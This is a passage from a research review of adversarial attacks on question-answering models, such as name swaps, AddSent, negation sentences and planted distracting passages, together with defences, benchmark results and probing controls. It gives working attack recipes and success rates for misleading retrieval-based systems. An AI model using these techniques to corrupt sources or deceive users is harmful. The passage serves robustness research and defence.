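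Training on unanswerable questions makes a model less vulnerable to these attacks. With one round and 32 candidates, name swaps succeeded on 70% of questions against a model trained on the original SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions, and on 34% against one trained on SQuAD 2.0.

Using a better language model also reduces vulnerability. RoBERTa, also trained on SQuAD 2.0, was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT at the same budget. BERT was vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was, but only 17.5% of the altered questions that worked on RoBERTa also worked on BERT. An attacker could therefore use one model to predict which questions another is vulnerable on, but would usually have to search again for a name that works.

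### Training on altered questions

Welbl and colleagues tried two defences, both adding name-swapped questions to the training data with the label "no answer". Data augmentation swaps names at random, while adversarial training uses a small search (one round, 32 candidates) to find swaps that fool the model in its current state, and continues searching as the model learns. In both cases, they weighted the loss on the added questions a quarter as much as the loss on the normal data.

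| Training of BERT Large | Vulnerable, 32 candidates | Vulnerable, 256 candidates | Vulnerable, 256 held-out candidates | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 44.0% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| data augmentation | 4.5% | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| adversarial training | 11.0% | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random swaps gave more protection than swaps chosen to fool the model. Welbl and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfits to the attacks it finds.

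Augmentation left the overall F1 unchanged only because the test set has almost equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so a loss of 4.9 points on the answerable ones cancels a gain of 4.7 on the unanswerable ones. If 90% of users' questions were answerable, the same model's F1 would fall from about 77 to 73.

The way these models abstain explains why they do worse on answerable questions after this training. Training raises the no-answer score of the swapped question, which differs from the original by only one name. If the model has not learned to use the name, the no-answer score of the original rises too, and the model may abstain on a question it used to answer correctly.

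A greater tendency to abstain does not explain all of the protection. Adversarial training lowered the score on answerable questions by only 0.7 points but roughly halved the vulnerability. The trade-off also varied with the data. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, augmentation reduced the smaller BERT model's vulnerability from 37.3% to 20.8% and raised its F1 on answerable questions from 53.1 to 53.6, while adversarial training lowered that F1 to 50.4.

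A defended model might have memorised the names used in training. To test this, Welbl and colleagues repeated the attack with an equally large set of names not used in training, and the defences worked about as well as before. This rules out memorisation of particular names, but not a simpler surface cue. Most of the thousands of possible replacement names do not occur in the passage, so a model could learn to abstain whenever the question contains a name that the passage lacks, and the held-out names would usually trigger the same rule.

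Another experiment suggests that the model learned more than this. Welbl and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on passages with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question, and tested it on passages with several. Adding swapped questions to the training data raised F1 from 63.1 to 66.6 for people, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. A rule about missing names would not help the model choose between two dates in a passage. These scores are still well below the 78 to 82 reached with training data that lacked the one-candidate restriction.

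Taking the replacement name from the passage itself blocks the missing-name cue more directly. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, turned "How old was Beyoncé when she met LaTavia Roberson?" into a question about meeting Kelly Rowland, who appears in the same passage. Adding such questions to the SQuAD 2.0 training data raised BERT Large's F1 from 81.2 to 83.6, but RoBERTa Large's stayed at about 88.7.

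Gautam and colleagues also found a loss on answerable questions, and suggest wrong labels as one cause. A passage about a video game may give its launch dates in both North America and Japan, so swapping the places yields another answerable question. They estimate that about 20% of their swapped questions are still answerable, and training on these teaches the model to abstain when it should answer. (By the same annotators' standards, 17% of SQuAD 2.0's human-written unanswerable questions were answerable as well.)

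Using fewer swapped questions may be a reasonable compromise. In their experiments, using 5,000 greatly improved performance on unanswerable questions, with little loss on answerable ones. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) had already used same-passage name swaps, mixing 4,000 of them with 4,000 questions paired with the wrong passage. Enlarging this set did not significantly improve results.

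### Language models asked about things that are not there

Welbl and colleagues searched for the most damaging name to substitute into a question. Research on language models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly measured how often they answer unanswerable questions, without such a search. The reported rates are therefore closer to averages over questions than to worst cases, and an attacker who could try thousands of names would probably fool the models more often.

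Roig (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* He generated documents from a database, so he knew what they contained, and asked 35 open-weight models about entities that appeared nowhere in them or details that a particular document lacked. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented an answer to 1.2% of these questions, and the median model to about 25%. A model that is good at finding answers may still invent them when there are none. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, found the right fact in 90% of questions about a single document but also invented answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones.

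Longer inputs made most models worse. None of the 11 models Roig tested with 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%, and GLM 4.6 went from 7% to about 70%. One possible reason is that longer documents contain more facts that resemble the missing one.

The trade-off that Welbl and colleagues found in training also appears across finished models. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) started with questions that all the leading models they tested answered correctly. They then had language models edit the question or passage to introduce a flaw, such as a false premise, a contradiction or a missing fact. Mild edits were supposed to leave the question answerable, and stronger ones to make it unanswerable. Models that wrongly answered less often tended to wrongly refuse more often (a correlation of −0.78). GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused,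 but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

The best "refusal accuracy" was 73.0% with a single passage (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several documents (DeepSeek-R1). A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, so a model could correctly judge that a question was unanswerable and still be marked wrong. Models often said that information was missing when the question had a different flaw.

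A high detection rate for false premises can mislead in the same way as a high abstention rate. In *IRB* (2026), a benchmark that includes false-premise questions, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 seemed best at spotting them, but they also tended to label sound questions as having false premises. The other models often missed the false premise. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) gives an example of this failure in systems that answer from retrieved legal texts. The question was how European data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but many systems explained how the requirement works. The study had few questions of this type, so it treats the result as preliminary.

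Whether step-by-step reasoning helps is unclear. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, some with false premises, and found that training models to reason worsened their abstention by 24% on average. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and its refusal accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. *IRB*, however, describes reasoning models as generally more reliable. These results need not conflict, since extra training and extra reasoning time are different changes, but they give little reason to expect reasoning alone to fix undersensitivity.

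An attacker can also leave the question alone and swap the name in the passage. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, did this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. For example, he replaced the singer Tami Lynn with "Anne Archer" in the passage that answered the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". He instructed the models to use only the supplied passages and to abstain if these were insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of the time when the passages were related to the question but lacked the answer, compared with an average of 41.6% (range 13.6% to 74.3%) when one passage contained a swapped name.

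Setiawan counts all of these answers as failures because the edited passage is false. But a model that answers "Anne Archer" is following its instructions, and the edited passage does answer the question under the definition of answerability used here. About 63% of the answers repeated the planted name, and another 3% gave the true one, presumably from memory. The remaining third matched neither, and these are the clearer errors. Making the models abstain when an answer conflicted with the one they gave without any passages reduced the answer rate to 13.3%. It also made them abstain on many questions they had answered correctly, because the check tests whether the passage agrees with the model's memory, not whether it contains an answer.

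## Adding sentences that contradict the question

Setiawan replaced the true answer in a passage with a false one. An attacker can also leave the passage intact and add a sentence that resembles the question but contradicts one of its details. In an example from Jia and Liang, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence names a quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The passage still contains the correct answer, so a good model should give the same reply as before.

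The 2017 models could not abstain and usually answered with the name in the added sentence. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 often abstain instead. On a test set of questions they had answered correctly, adding a version of the sentence with the word "not" makes them abstain about 40% of the time.

### How AddSent builds a sentence

The first three of the four steps in Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, turn a question into a statement containing a fake answer. One of their examples starts with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program first replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real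 one, from a list with one fake answer for each of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park". In the third step, about 50 grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

Such sentences are often ungrammatical, so in the last step five crowdworkers each correct the sentence. Three others then reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer. AddSent tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

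Across sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to 46.6 with AddOneSent. About ten points of AddSent's effect therefore come from having up to five tries. Extra tries also lower people's scores, because one of several groups of readers is likely to make an ordinary mistake. Their F1 fell by 13.1 points with AddSent and 3.4 with AddOneSent. When AddSent caused one of the four main models to answer incorrectly, the model took its answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people.

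Jia and Liang tried adding ten words of gibberish, using a search to pick words that would do as much damage as possible. When the search could use only common English words, the average F1 of four models fell to 46.1. When it could also use the question's own words, F1 fell to 6.7. Shared words therefore add a lot to the damage, although a search can do considerable harm without them. Jia and Liang did not test an unrelated sentence of the same length as a control.

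Word overlap also helps explain why AddSent failed on some questions. For an ensemble of BiDAF, a recurrent reading model from 2016, 41.5% of the questions on which the attack failed shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those on which it succeeded. The attack also failed more often on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word, and in a short question that may remove most of the added sentence's resemblance to the question.

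Training on the attack gave little protection against variants of it. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with AddSent sentences that crowdworkers had not corrected, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

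Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report a much better result for ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. The standard version gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions. After they added AddSent examples to the training data, it scored 90.0% and 88.4%. However, they trained on 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the size of the development set from which Jia and Liang built AddSent. The retrained model had probably seen many of the test questions, so the two similar scores are not good evidence that retraining fixed the weakness.

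### Keeping the words the model relies on

AddSent changes words regardless of how much the model uses them. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that this makes many attacks fail. They computed attributions for a 2018 reading model and took 1,000 pairs, each consisting of an AddSent sentence and a question the model had originally answered correctly. The sentence fooled the model in 508 pairs.

They then checked whether the added sentence was missing any noun or adjective that had a high attribution in the question. The attack failed in 63% of cases when one was missing and in 40% when none was. These percentages imply that the groups contained about 400 and 600 pairs, so the difference is too large to be chance.

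One failed attack targeted a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia. The added sentence gave Adelaide's rank in New Zealand and did not change the model's answer, which depended heavily on the word "Australia". When Mudrakarta and colleagues put "Australia" back into the sentence, the attack succeeded. They repaired several other failed sentences in this way but report no success rate for the method. In three of their five published repairs, they also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, which may have helped the attacks succeed.

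Another weakness of the comparison is that a sentence that lacks an important word may also lack more of the question's other words, and Jia and Liang's results suggest that this alone would weaken the attack. A stricter test would change the same number of words in every sentence, choosing words with high attributions in some sentences and words with low attributions in others.

In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) exploit word matching in two ways. In the sentence that contains the answer, they replace the words shared with the question with synonyms. They then append a version of the original sentence that keeps the shared words but changes the names and the answer. This lowered BERT's F1 on the original SQuAD from 88.2 to 50.9, though people judged that the correct answer had survived in only 79% of the edited passages. The attack was almost as effective when it edited the shared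 words in random order instead of ranking them by importance, with an F1 of 52.3.

They also directly measured how much BERT relied on matching words between the question and the answer sentence. BERT lost only 1.8 points when they cut the answer sentence down to the answer and the content words shared with the question, but 16.7 points when they removed just those shared words.

### Models that can abstain

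The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble their passages, so a model trained on them should be good at noticing when an added sentence does not quite fit the question. Tran and colleagues tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a BERT variant that learns by predicting runs of missing words. They trained one copy of each model on the original SQuAD and another on SQuAD 2.0, then attacked answerable questions with an automatic version of AddOneSent that uses no crowdworkers.

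| Model and training data | F1 lost | F1 lost when forced to answer | Right answer became wrong answer | Right answer became "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD | 24.6 | – | 28.7% | – |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 10.9% | 14.7% |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 21.0 | – | 24.5% | – |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 2.0 | 26.8 | 16.4 | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD | 22.9 | – | 26.7% | – |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 8.3% | 20.1% |

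Measured by F1, training on unanswerable questions did not help, and it made RoBERTa and SpanBERT more vulnerable. But while the attack led the RoBERTa trained on SQuAD to give wrong answers to 24.5% of the questions, the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave wrong answers to 8.0% and abstained on another 20.5%. F1 scores an abstention on an answerable question as zero, the same as an answer with no correct words. The second model is safer for users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

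Tran and colleagues then removed the option to abstain, so the models always returned their best span. Without an attack, both copies of each model scored about the same (91.5 and 91.4 for RoBERTa). Under attack, the copies trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost four to eight fewer points than the other copies. They were better at ranking the correct span above the fake one, but when they could abstain, the no-answer score was often higher than both.

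On the questions where the attack had made RoBERTa abstain, its best span scored an F1 of only 44.7, so many of those spans were wrong. Forcing an answer also would not work for a system that receives unanswerable questions, because it would answer all of them. The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis, since it shows that much of the drop in performance comes from misjudging whether a question can be answered rather than from choosing the wrong span.

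The advantage also appeared on five other datasets. When the models were forced to answer, those trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost an average of 11.4 points under attack and the others lost 15.2. The exception was HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several paragraphs. The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 also lost less there, but they started from a lower score and still scored lower under attack.

The same kind of sentence can be added when the question is unanswerable. For example, one question asks about a desert to the south near Arizona, and the added sentence describes a desert to the north near Burbank. F1 fell by only 1.1 to 3.8 points, but many predictions changed. BERT switched from correctly abstaining to answering on 10.4% of the questions, and from wrongly answering to abstaining on 7.4%. For SpanBERT, the figures were 11.2% and 10.1%. The added sentence seems to disturb the judgement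 in both directions here, whereas on answerable questions it strongly tends to cause abstention.

### A near-copy of the question with "not"

If a mismatched sentence makes these models abstain, one that resembles the question more closely and contradicts it more plainly might do so more often. Tran and colleagues built such a sentence by putting "not" before the question's first adjective, choosing a fake answer, and combining the negated question and the fake answer into a statement. For example, one question asks which choice "is typically left independent", and the answer is "encoding". The attack adds that "base64 choice is typically left not independent". Unlike AddOneSent, this negation attack keeps the question's nouns, adjectives and names.

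The attack lowered F1 on answerable questions by 57 to 61 points, to between 21 and 29. Models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of the questions, and from a correct answer to a wrong one on another 18% to 23%. These results are given as ranges rather than by model because the BERT and RoBERTa rows in the paper's tables for this attack appear to be swapped. BERT's score without an attack is listed as 84.8, which is RoBERTa's score elsewhere in the paper, and RoBERTa's is listed as close to BERT's usual score.

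Tran and colleagues designed the negation attack to cause abstention, but abstentions were not a clearly larger share of the newly wrong replies (62% to 72%) than under AddOneSent (57% to 72%). The negation attack differed mainly in causing more than twice as many errors of both kinds. One likely reason is that its sentence keeps all the words the model relies on. Mudrakarta and colleagues had found that AddSent was more successful when its sentence did the same.

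Some of the sentences are strange, such as "The most not important type of Norman art is preserved in churches frescos." Tran and colleagues labeled 100 negation sentences and found 43 fluent and meaningful, 49 meaningful but not fluent, and 8 meaningless. Of 100 AddOneSent sentences from their automatic version, 31 were meaningless. Unlike Jia and Liang, they did not ask people to answer the attacked questions. A reader would probably still find "encoding" easily, but a human score would show how much of a 60-point loss is due to the models.

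### Judging by the most similar sentence

Tran and colleagues suspect that training on SQuAD 2.0 teaches models to find the sentence most like the question and decide from that sentence alone whether the question is answerable. A model using this shortcut answers if the sentence agrees with the question and abstains if some detail conflicts.

This rule would work well on SQuAD 2.0. About half of its unanswerable questions rely on a small change of wording, so the sentence most like the question contains the conflicting detail. An answerable question usually has its answer in the sentence most like it. A model can therefore finish training without learning to check other sentences after it finds a conflict. The attack puts a conflicting sentence and one that answers the question in the same passage, a combination missing from the data.

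The results fit this explanation, but Tran and colleagues did not test alternatives. The model might have learned that "not" signals an unanswerable question, as Sen and Saffari's counts suggest for negation words in questions. To tell these explanations apart, one could add a near-copy of the question with a different name instead of "not", and separately add "not" to an unrelated sentence. If the near-copy worked as well as the original attack, "not" would be unimportant to the attack.

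A later experiment suggests that SQuAD 2.0's edited questions are only part of the cause. Tran and Kretchmar also trained models on SQuAD AGent, which has the same answerable questions but whose unanswerable questions were not written to resemble a passage. Each unanswerable question is paired with a passage that came up in a search for the answer but does not contain it. Models with standard training on SQuAD AGent still lost an average of 43.4 points to the negation attack, compared with 53.6 for those trained on SQuAD 2.0. Tran and Kretchmar do not separate abstentions from wrong answers in these results, so the two groups of models may have failed in different ways.

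### A new loss and a second answer

Tran and Kretchmar proposed two changes to training. The first is to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Standard training treats the special first token as the "answer" to every unanswerable question. They wanted the model to learn instead that such a question has no answer anywhere in the input.

Their loss has two parts. Let $s_k$ be the model's score for token *k* as the start of an answer, and let *n* be the number of tokens. The first part converts the scores into shares that sum to 1:

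$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}$$

On an answerable question, training raises the correct token's share, as before. On an unanswerable one, the target share is $1/n$ for every token, so no position should stand out. Equal shares don't determine the level of the scores, since adding 10 to every score leaves every $p_k$ unchanged. The second part sets that level by scoring each token separately. It turns the token's score into a probability $\sigma(s_k) = 1/(1+e^{-s_k})$ that the answer starts there, and penalises the model if this probability is high for a wrong token or low for the right one. It does the same with the end scores.

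The first part has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. For a token in an unanswerable example, the gradient of the total loss is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \sigma(s_k) + 2\left(p_k - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If $s_k$ is zero or more, $\sigma(s_k)$ is at least 0.5. With *n* = 384, as in these experiments, the other term is at least about −0.005. The gradient is therefore positive, and training pushes the score down until it is negative. The trained model abstains when the best span has a negative total score. It no longer compares that span with a no-answer score, so an added sentence can't cause abstention by raising the no-answer score.

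The second change, to the data, gives about 20% of SQuAD's answerable questions a second, invented answer. These questions originally have only one answer in their passages, which Tran and Kretchmar thought might encourage the shortcut. To find a plausible second answer, they paired each question with ten other passages, ran ten trained models on the pairs, and took the most common prediction that differed from the true answer. ChatGPT turned the question and this prediction into a statement, which they inserted at a random point between sentences in the original passage. For a question about which resolution made genocide a prosecutable act in 1948, the new sentence gives "Resolution 46/3" as the answer. During training, both this and the true answer count as correct.

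The table gives average F1 on answerable questions for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, all trained on SQuAD 2.0.

| Training | No attack | AddOneSent | Negation attack | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 | 40.7 |
| new loss only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 41.3 |
| new loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 13.2 |

With both changes, the average loss fell by two thirds, and F1 under the negation attack more than doubled. Performance on answerable questions without an attack fell by about five points. The new loss function alone gave no protection. A model with this loss function has no separate no-answer score, so the added sentence must have lowered the score of the correct span or made a fake span score higher.

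The protection thus depends on the second answers. Tran and Kretchmar did not combine these with the standard loss on SQuAD 2.0, but they tested an equivalent combination on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. Second answers alone reduced the average drop in score under AddOneSent from 23.8 to 16.5 points. With the yes/no part of the new loss added, the drop was 17.1 points.

Tran and Kretchmar conclude that assuming each passage has only one answer is a learning shortcut that makes models vulnerable. This is plausible because, if a passage never has more than one answer, evidence for one sentence always counts against the others, and a model can simply pick the sentence most similar to the question. Training on passages with two correct answers may teach a model to judge each answer separately.

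However, the second answers give the model a second correct label and also add a sentence to the passage that closely resembles an attack, since both are statements made from the question and a fake answer. The model may have become robust only because it had seen such sentences before. Inserting the same sentences without labeling them as correct would separate the two explanations. The random positions rule out the possibility that the model learned to ignore the last sentence, as BiDAF had.

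Training on the invented second answers may also teach a bad habit, because it rewards the model for choosing either answer when a passage contradicts itself. If a passage credits two different resolutions with the same act, a careful system might point out the contradiction or abstain. Muhamed and colleagues count some contradictory passages as cases where a model should refuse. Tran and Kretchmar checked a different risk, that the model would extract an invented answer when nothing in the passage supported it, and found almost no change in F1 (78.4 compared with 78.8). They did not test passages with a real contradiction.

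### From one kind of unanswerable question to another

A model that relies on detecting a small conflict between the question and the most similar sentence should do poorly when no sentence is very similar, as in some SQuAD AGent cases. Elior Sulem, Jamaal Hay and Dan Roth released another test set, ACE-whQA, in 2021. Its unanswerable questions are either "competitive", meaning that the passage contains a name of the type the question asks for, such as a person for a "who" question, or paired with a passage that has no such name.

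Here are Tran and Kretchmar's average F1 scores for the three models. On unanswerable questions, these equal the abstention rate.

| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, standard | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, new method | Trained on AGent, standard | Trained on AGent, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, answerable | 83.3 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 83.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 81.1 | 27.4 | 34.1 |
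| SQuAD AGent, unanswerable | 47.3 | 65.7 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| ACE-whQA, answerable | 66.5 | 66.3 | – | – |
| ACE-whQA, competitive | 40.2 | 54.4 | – | – |
| ACE-whQA, not competitive | 60.8 | 78.3 | – | – |

Standard models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on three quarters of that dataset's unanswerable questions but on less than half of those in SQuAD AGent. For RoBERTa, this gap widened over three rounds of training. As the model learned to spot altered questions, it got worse at recognising passages that merely lacked the answer. Models trained on SQuAD AGent transferred even less well, abstaining on only 27.4% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

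The new method raised abstention on SQuAD AGent by 18.4 points, and the new loss without the second answers raised it by 14.4. So the loss helped with unfamiliar unanswerable questions, and the second answers helped against added sentences. For models trained on SQuAD AGent, the method raised abstention on SQuAD 2.0 by 6.7 points, about as much as on SQuAD AGent, so it did not close the gap between the two kinds of question.

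Part of the improvement may come from the model abstaining more often on all questions. On SQuAD 2.0, the new method gained 5.0 points on unanswerable questions and lost 4.9 on answerable ones. A developer could perhaps get a similar trade-off by adjusting a standard model's threshold. The gains on the other datasets look more genuine, because performance on ACE-whQA's answerable questions hardly changed. Comparing the two models at thresholds where they score the same on answerable questions would show how much of the improvement came from the new loss function.

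### Distracting passages and language models

Added text has also lowered the accuracy of language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that three Llama 3 models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, scored substantially lower on Jia and Liang's attacked questions than on ordinary SQuAD questions. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) describes a stronger attack, which adds whole fake paragraphs that lead step by step to a wrong answer. Adding four such paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0 on 250 questions.

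*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) describes the later experiment most similar to the negation attack. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages that resemble an answer without providing one. Some passages mention a wrong answer only to deny it, for example by calling it a common misconception. Others hedge a wrong answer with words like "may have", describe a hypothetical case, or discuss a related topic. The researchers also collected misleading passages with a search engine.

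To measure how distracting a passage was, they gave it to a model with the question and an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The score is the probability that the model fails to do so:

$$\mathrm{DE} = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE})$$

Among the passages Claude wrote, hedged ones were the most distracting on average, and ones on a related topic were the least. In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the distracting passage says many people wrongly believe it first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage's distraction score was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B but 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B named the wrong film even when the prompt also included the correct passage.

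Amiraz and colleagues then paired a correct passage with a distracting one and tested seven models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Highly distracting passages, those with scores above 0.8, lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Passages with scores below 0.2, a rough control, lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. For each model, the drop was 5 to 8 points larger with the highly distracting passages. Even the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost 5.9 points in total. The same passages tended to distract different models, so an attacker could choose passages using one model and use them against another.

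These losses are much smaller than the 57 to 61 points in Tran and colleagues' experiment, but Amiraz and colleagues mixed passages of all types in this test, and none was a near-copy of the question with "not" inserted. When the correct passage is present, they report only accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether a model gave the wrong answer or abstained. Their distraction score rises when a model answers although it should abstain, which is the opposite of the error that the negation attack mainly causes.

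The way language models handle "not" also gives some reason to expect wrong answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, using a dataset of about 105,000 examples. When a model had answered the original prompt correctly, the negated prompt required a different answer, but models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of these cases, depending on the model. A model that overlooks "not" might treat "base64 choice is typically left not independent" as a second answer to the question and reply "base64" instead of abstaining. However, the study's prompts did not include a passage with the correct answer, and such a passage would make the mistake easier to avoid.

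## How much of answerability can be predicted from word counts alone

A language model that answers an unanswerable question may still have activations that mark the question as unanswerable, as He and Chen found in a vision-language model. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to predict a label. But if the unanswerable questions in a dataset use different words from the answerable ones, the activations will reflect those words, and the probe may score well by learning only the vocabulary.

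One can measure how much of answerability word counts predict by training a separate classifier only on the counts of words in each question. It multiplies each word's count by a weight and adds up the results. Word order makes no difference, so "Did Rome conquer Greece?" and "Did Greece conquer Rome?" get the same score. The classifier also has no access to a passage or the language model, so its success can come only from vocabulary. A probe is usually the same kind of weighted sum, but over the thousands of numbers in the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If the probe does much better than the word-count classifier, the activations contain information beyond word counts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, notes that probing studies usually omit controls of this kind.

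Most of the comparisons below use AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Suppose three unanswerable questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a score with a high AUROC can still mislabel many questions if the cut-off is badly chosen.

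### Opinions and philosophy in SelfAware

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) compared probes with word counts on five open models from 2024, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One dataset, SelfAware, has unanswerable questions that are philosophical or subjective, or have no agreed scientific answer, such as "What is a happy life?" and "Do you like to go to the mountains?". Its answerable questions are factual and come from other sources. Wagner used 150 questions of each kind for most models.

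Word counts alone predicted answerability in SelfAware with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probes. Wagner concludes that most of the signal in this dataset is available from the surface of the text, and that the probes' scores on it aren't clean evidence that the models represent answerability internally.

The word-count classifier's AUROC of 0.87 means that it puts 13% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% to 3% for the probes. Some of this gap may still come from wording. A word-count classifier trained on a few hundred questions cannot use words that were absent from its training data, while a language model's activations for "joy" resemble those for "happiness". A probe could therefore generalise better about the typical vocabulary of philosophical questions without detecting answerability.

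However, a predictive cue in the data does not prove that a model uses it. The 0.87 is a fact about SelfAware's questions, not about any language model. A probe could reach 0.98 by relying on meaning alone. Testing whether it uses the cue requires questions where the cue points to the wrong label, as in the attacks in earlier sections. For example, "Who wrote *As You Like It*?" contains "you like" but has a definite answer. If a probe trained on SelfAware gave many such questions high scores for unanswerability, it would probably be relying on the words. Wagner did not run this test.

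Wagner also checked whether the probes merely measure how hard a question is for the model. Probes trained only on unanswerable questions and answerable questions that the model got right still separated the answerable questions it got wrong from the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. This counts against difficulty as the explanation, but a vocabulary classifier would probably pass the same test, because all the answerable questions have the same factual style.

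Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, also object that SelfAware's labels are the same for every model. A question about whether one likes the mountains counts as unanswerable for every model and person, however much they know about mountains. Sorting these questions therefore tests reading comprehension, not the self-knowledge that the dataset's name suggests. This is less of a problem for an answerability classifier, whose output should depend on the question and the source. Some of SelfAware's word cues are reasonable evidence of unanswerability, since a question containing "do you like" usually asks for an opinion.

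### False premises from a single forum

Vocabulary is much less useful for predicting answerability in Wagner's other dataset, CREPE. All its questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter rest on a false presupposition. An example would be a question about why the Moon produces its own light. Wagner took 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises, none longer than 300 characters. The table gives the AUROC for each method, or the range across the five models if the result depends on the model.

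| Method | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| model's confidence in its answer (trained classifier) | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| asking the model whether the premise is false | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| trained probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| difference between average activations | – | 0.74–0.78 |

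The probes' scores fell about as much as those of the word counts, by between 0.26 and 0.28. Reliance on vocabulary could explain the probes' drop, but CREPE is also a harder task. A model needs the relevant fact to notice a false premise, and a small model may lack it. Wagner also notes that the annotations are somewhat ambiguous. Both problems would lower a probe's score even if it had never relied on vocabulary.

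Seo and colleagues propose measuring a model's self-knowledge by subtracting what is predictable from the question alone. Applied loosely here, with word counts as the part to subtract, the trained probes add 0.10 to 0.12 on SelfAware and 0.10 to 0.14 on CREPE. The benefit of the activations is thus about the same on both datasets, although the total scores are very different. (The comparison is rough, because a score on SelfAware could not have exceeded the word counts by more than 0.13.)

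The method in the last row of the table involves less training than the probe. It subtracts the average activations for one kind of question from the average for the other, and scores each question by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. It probably did better because a probe with thousands of weights easily overfits a few hundred examples.

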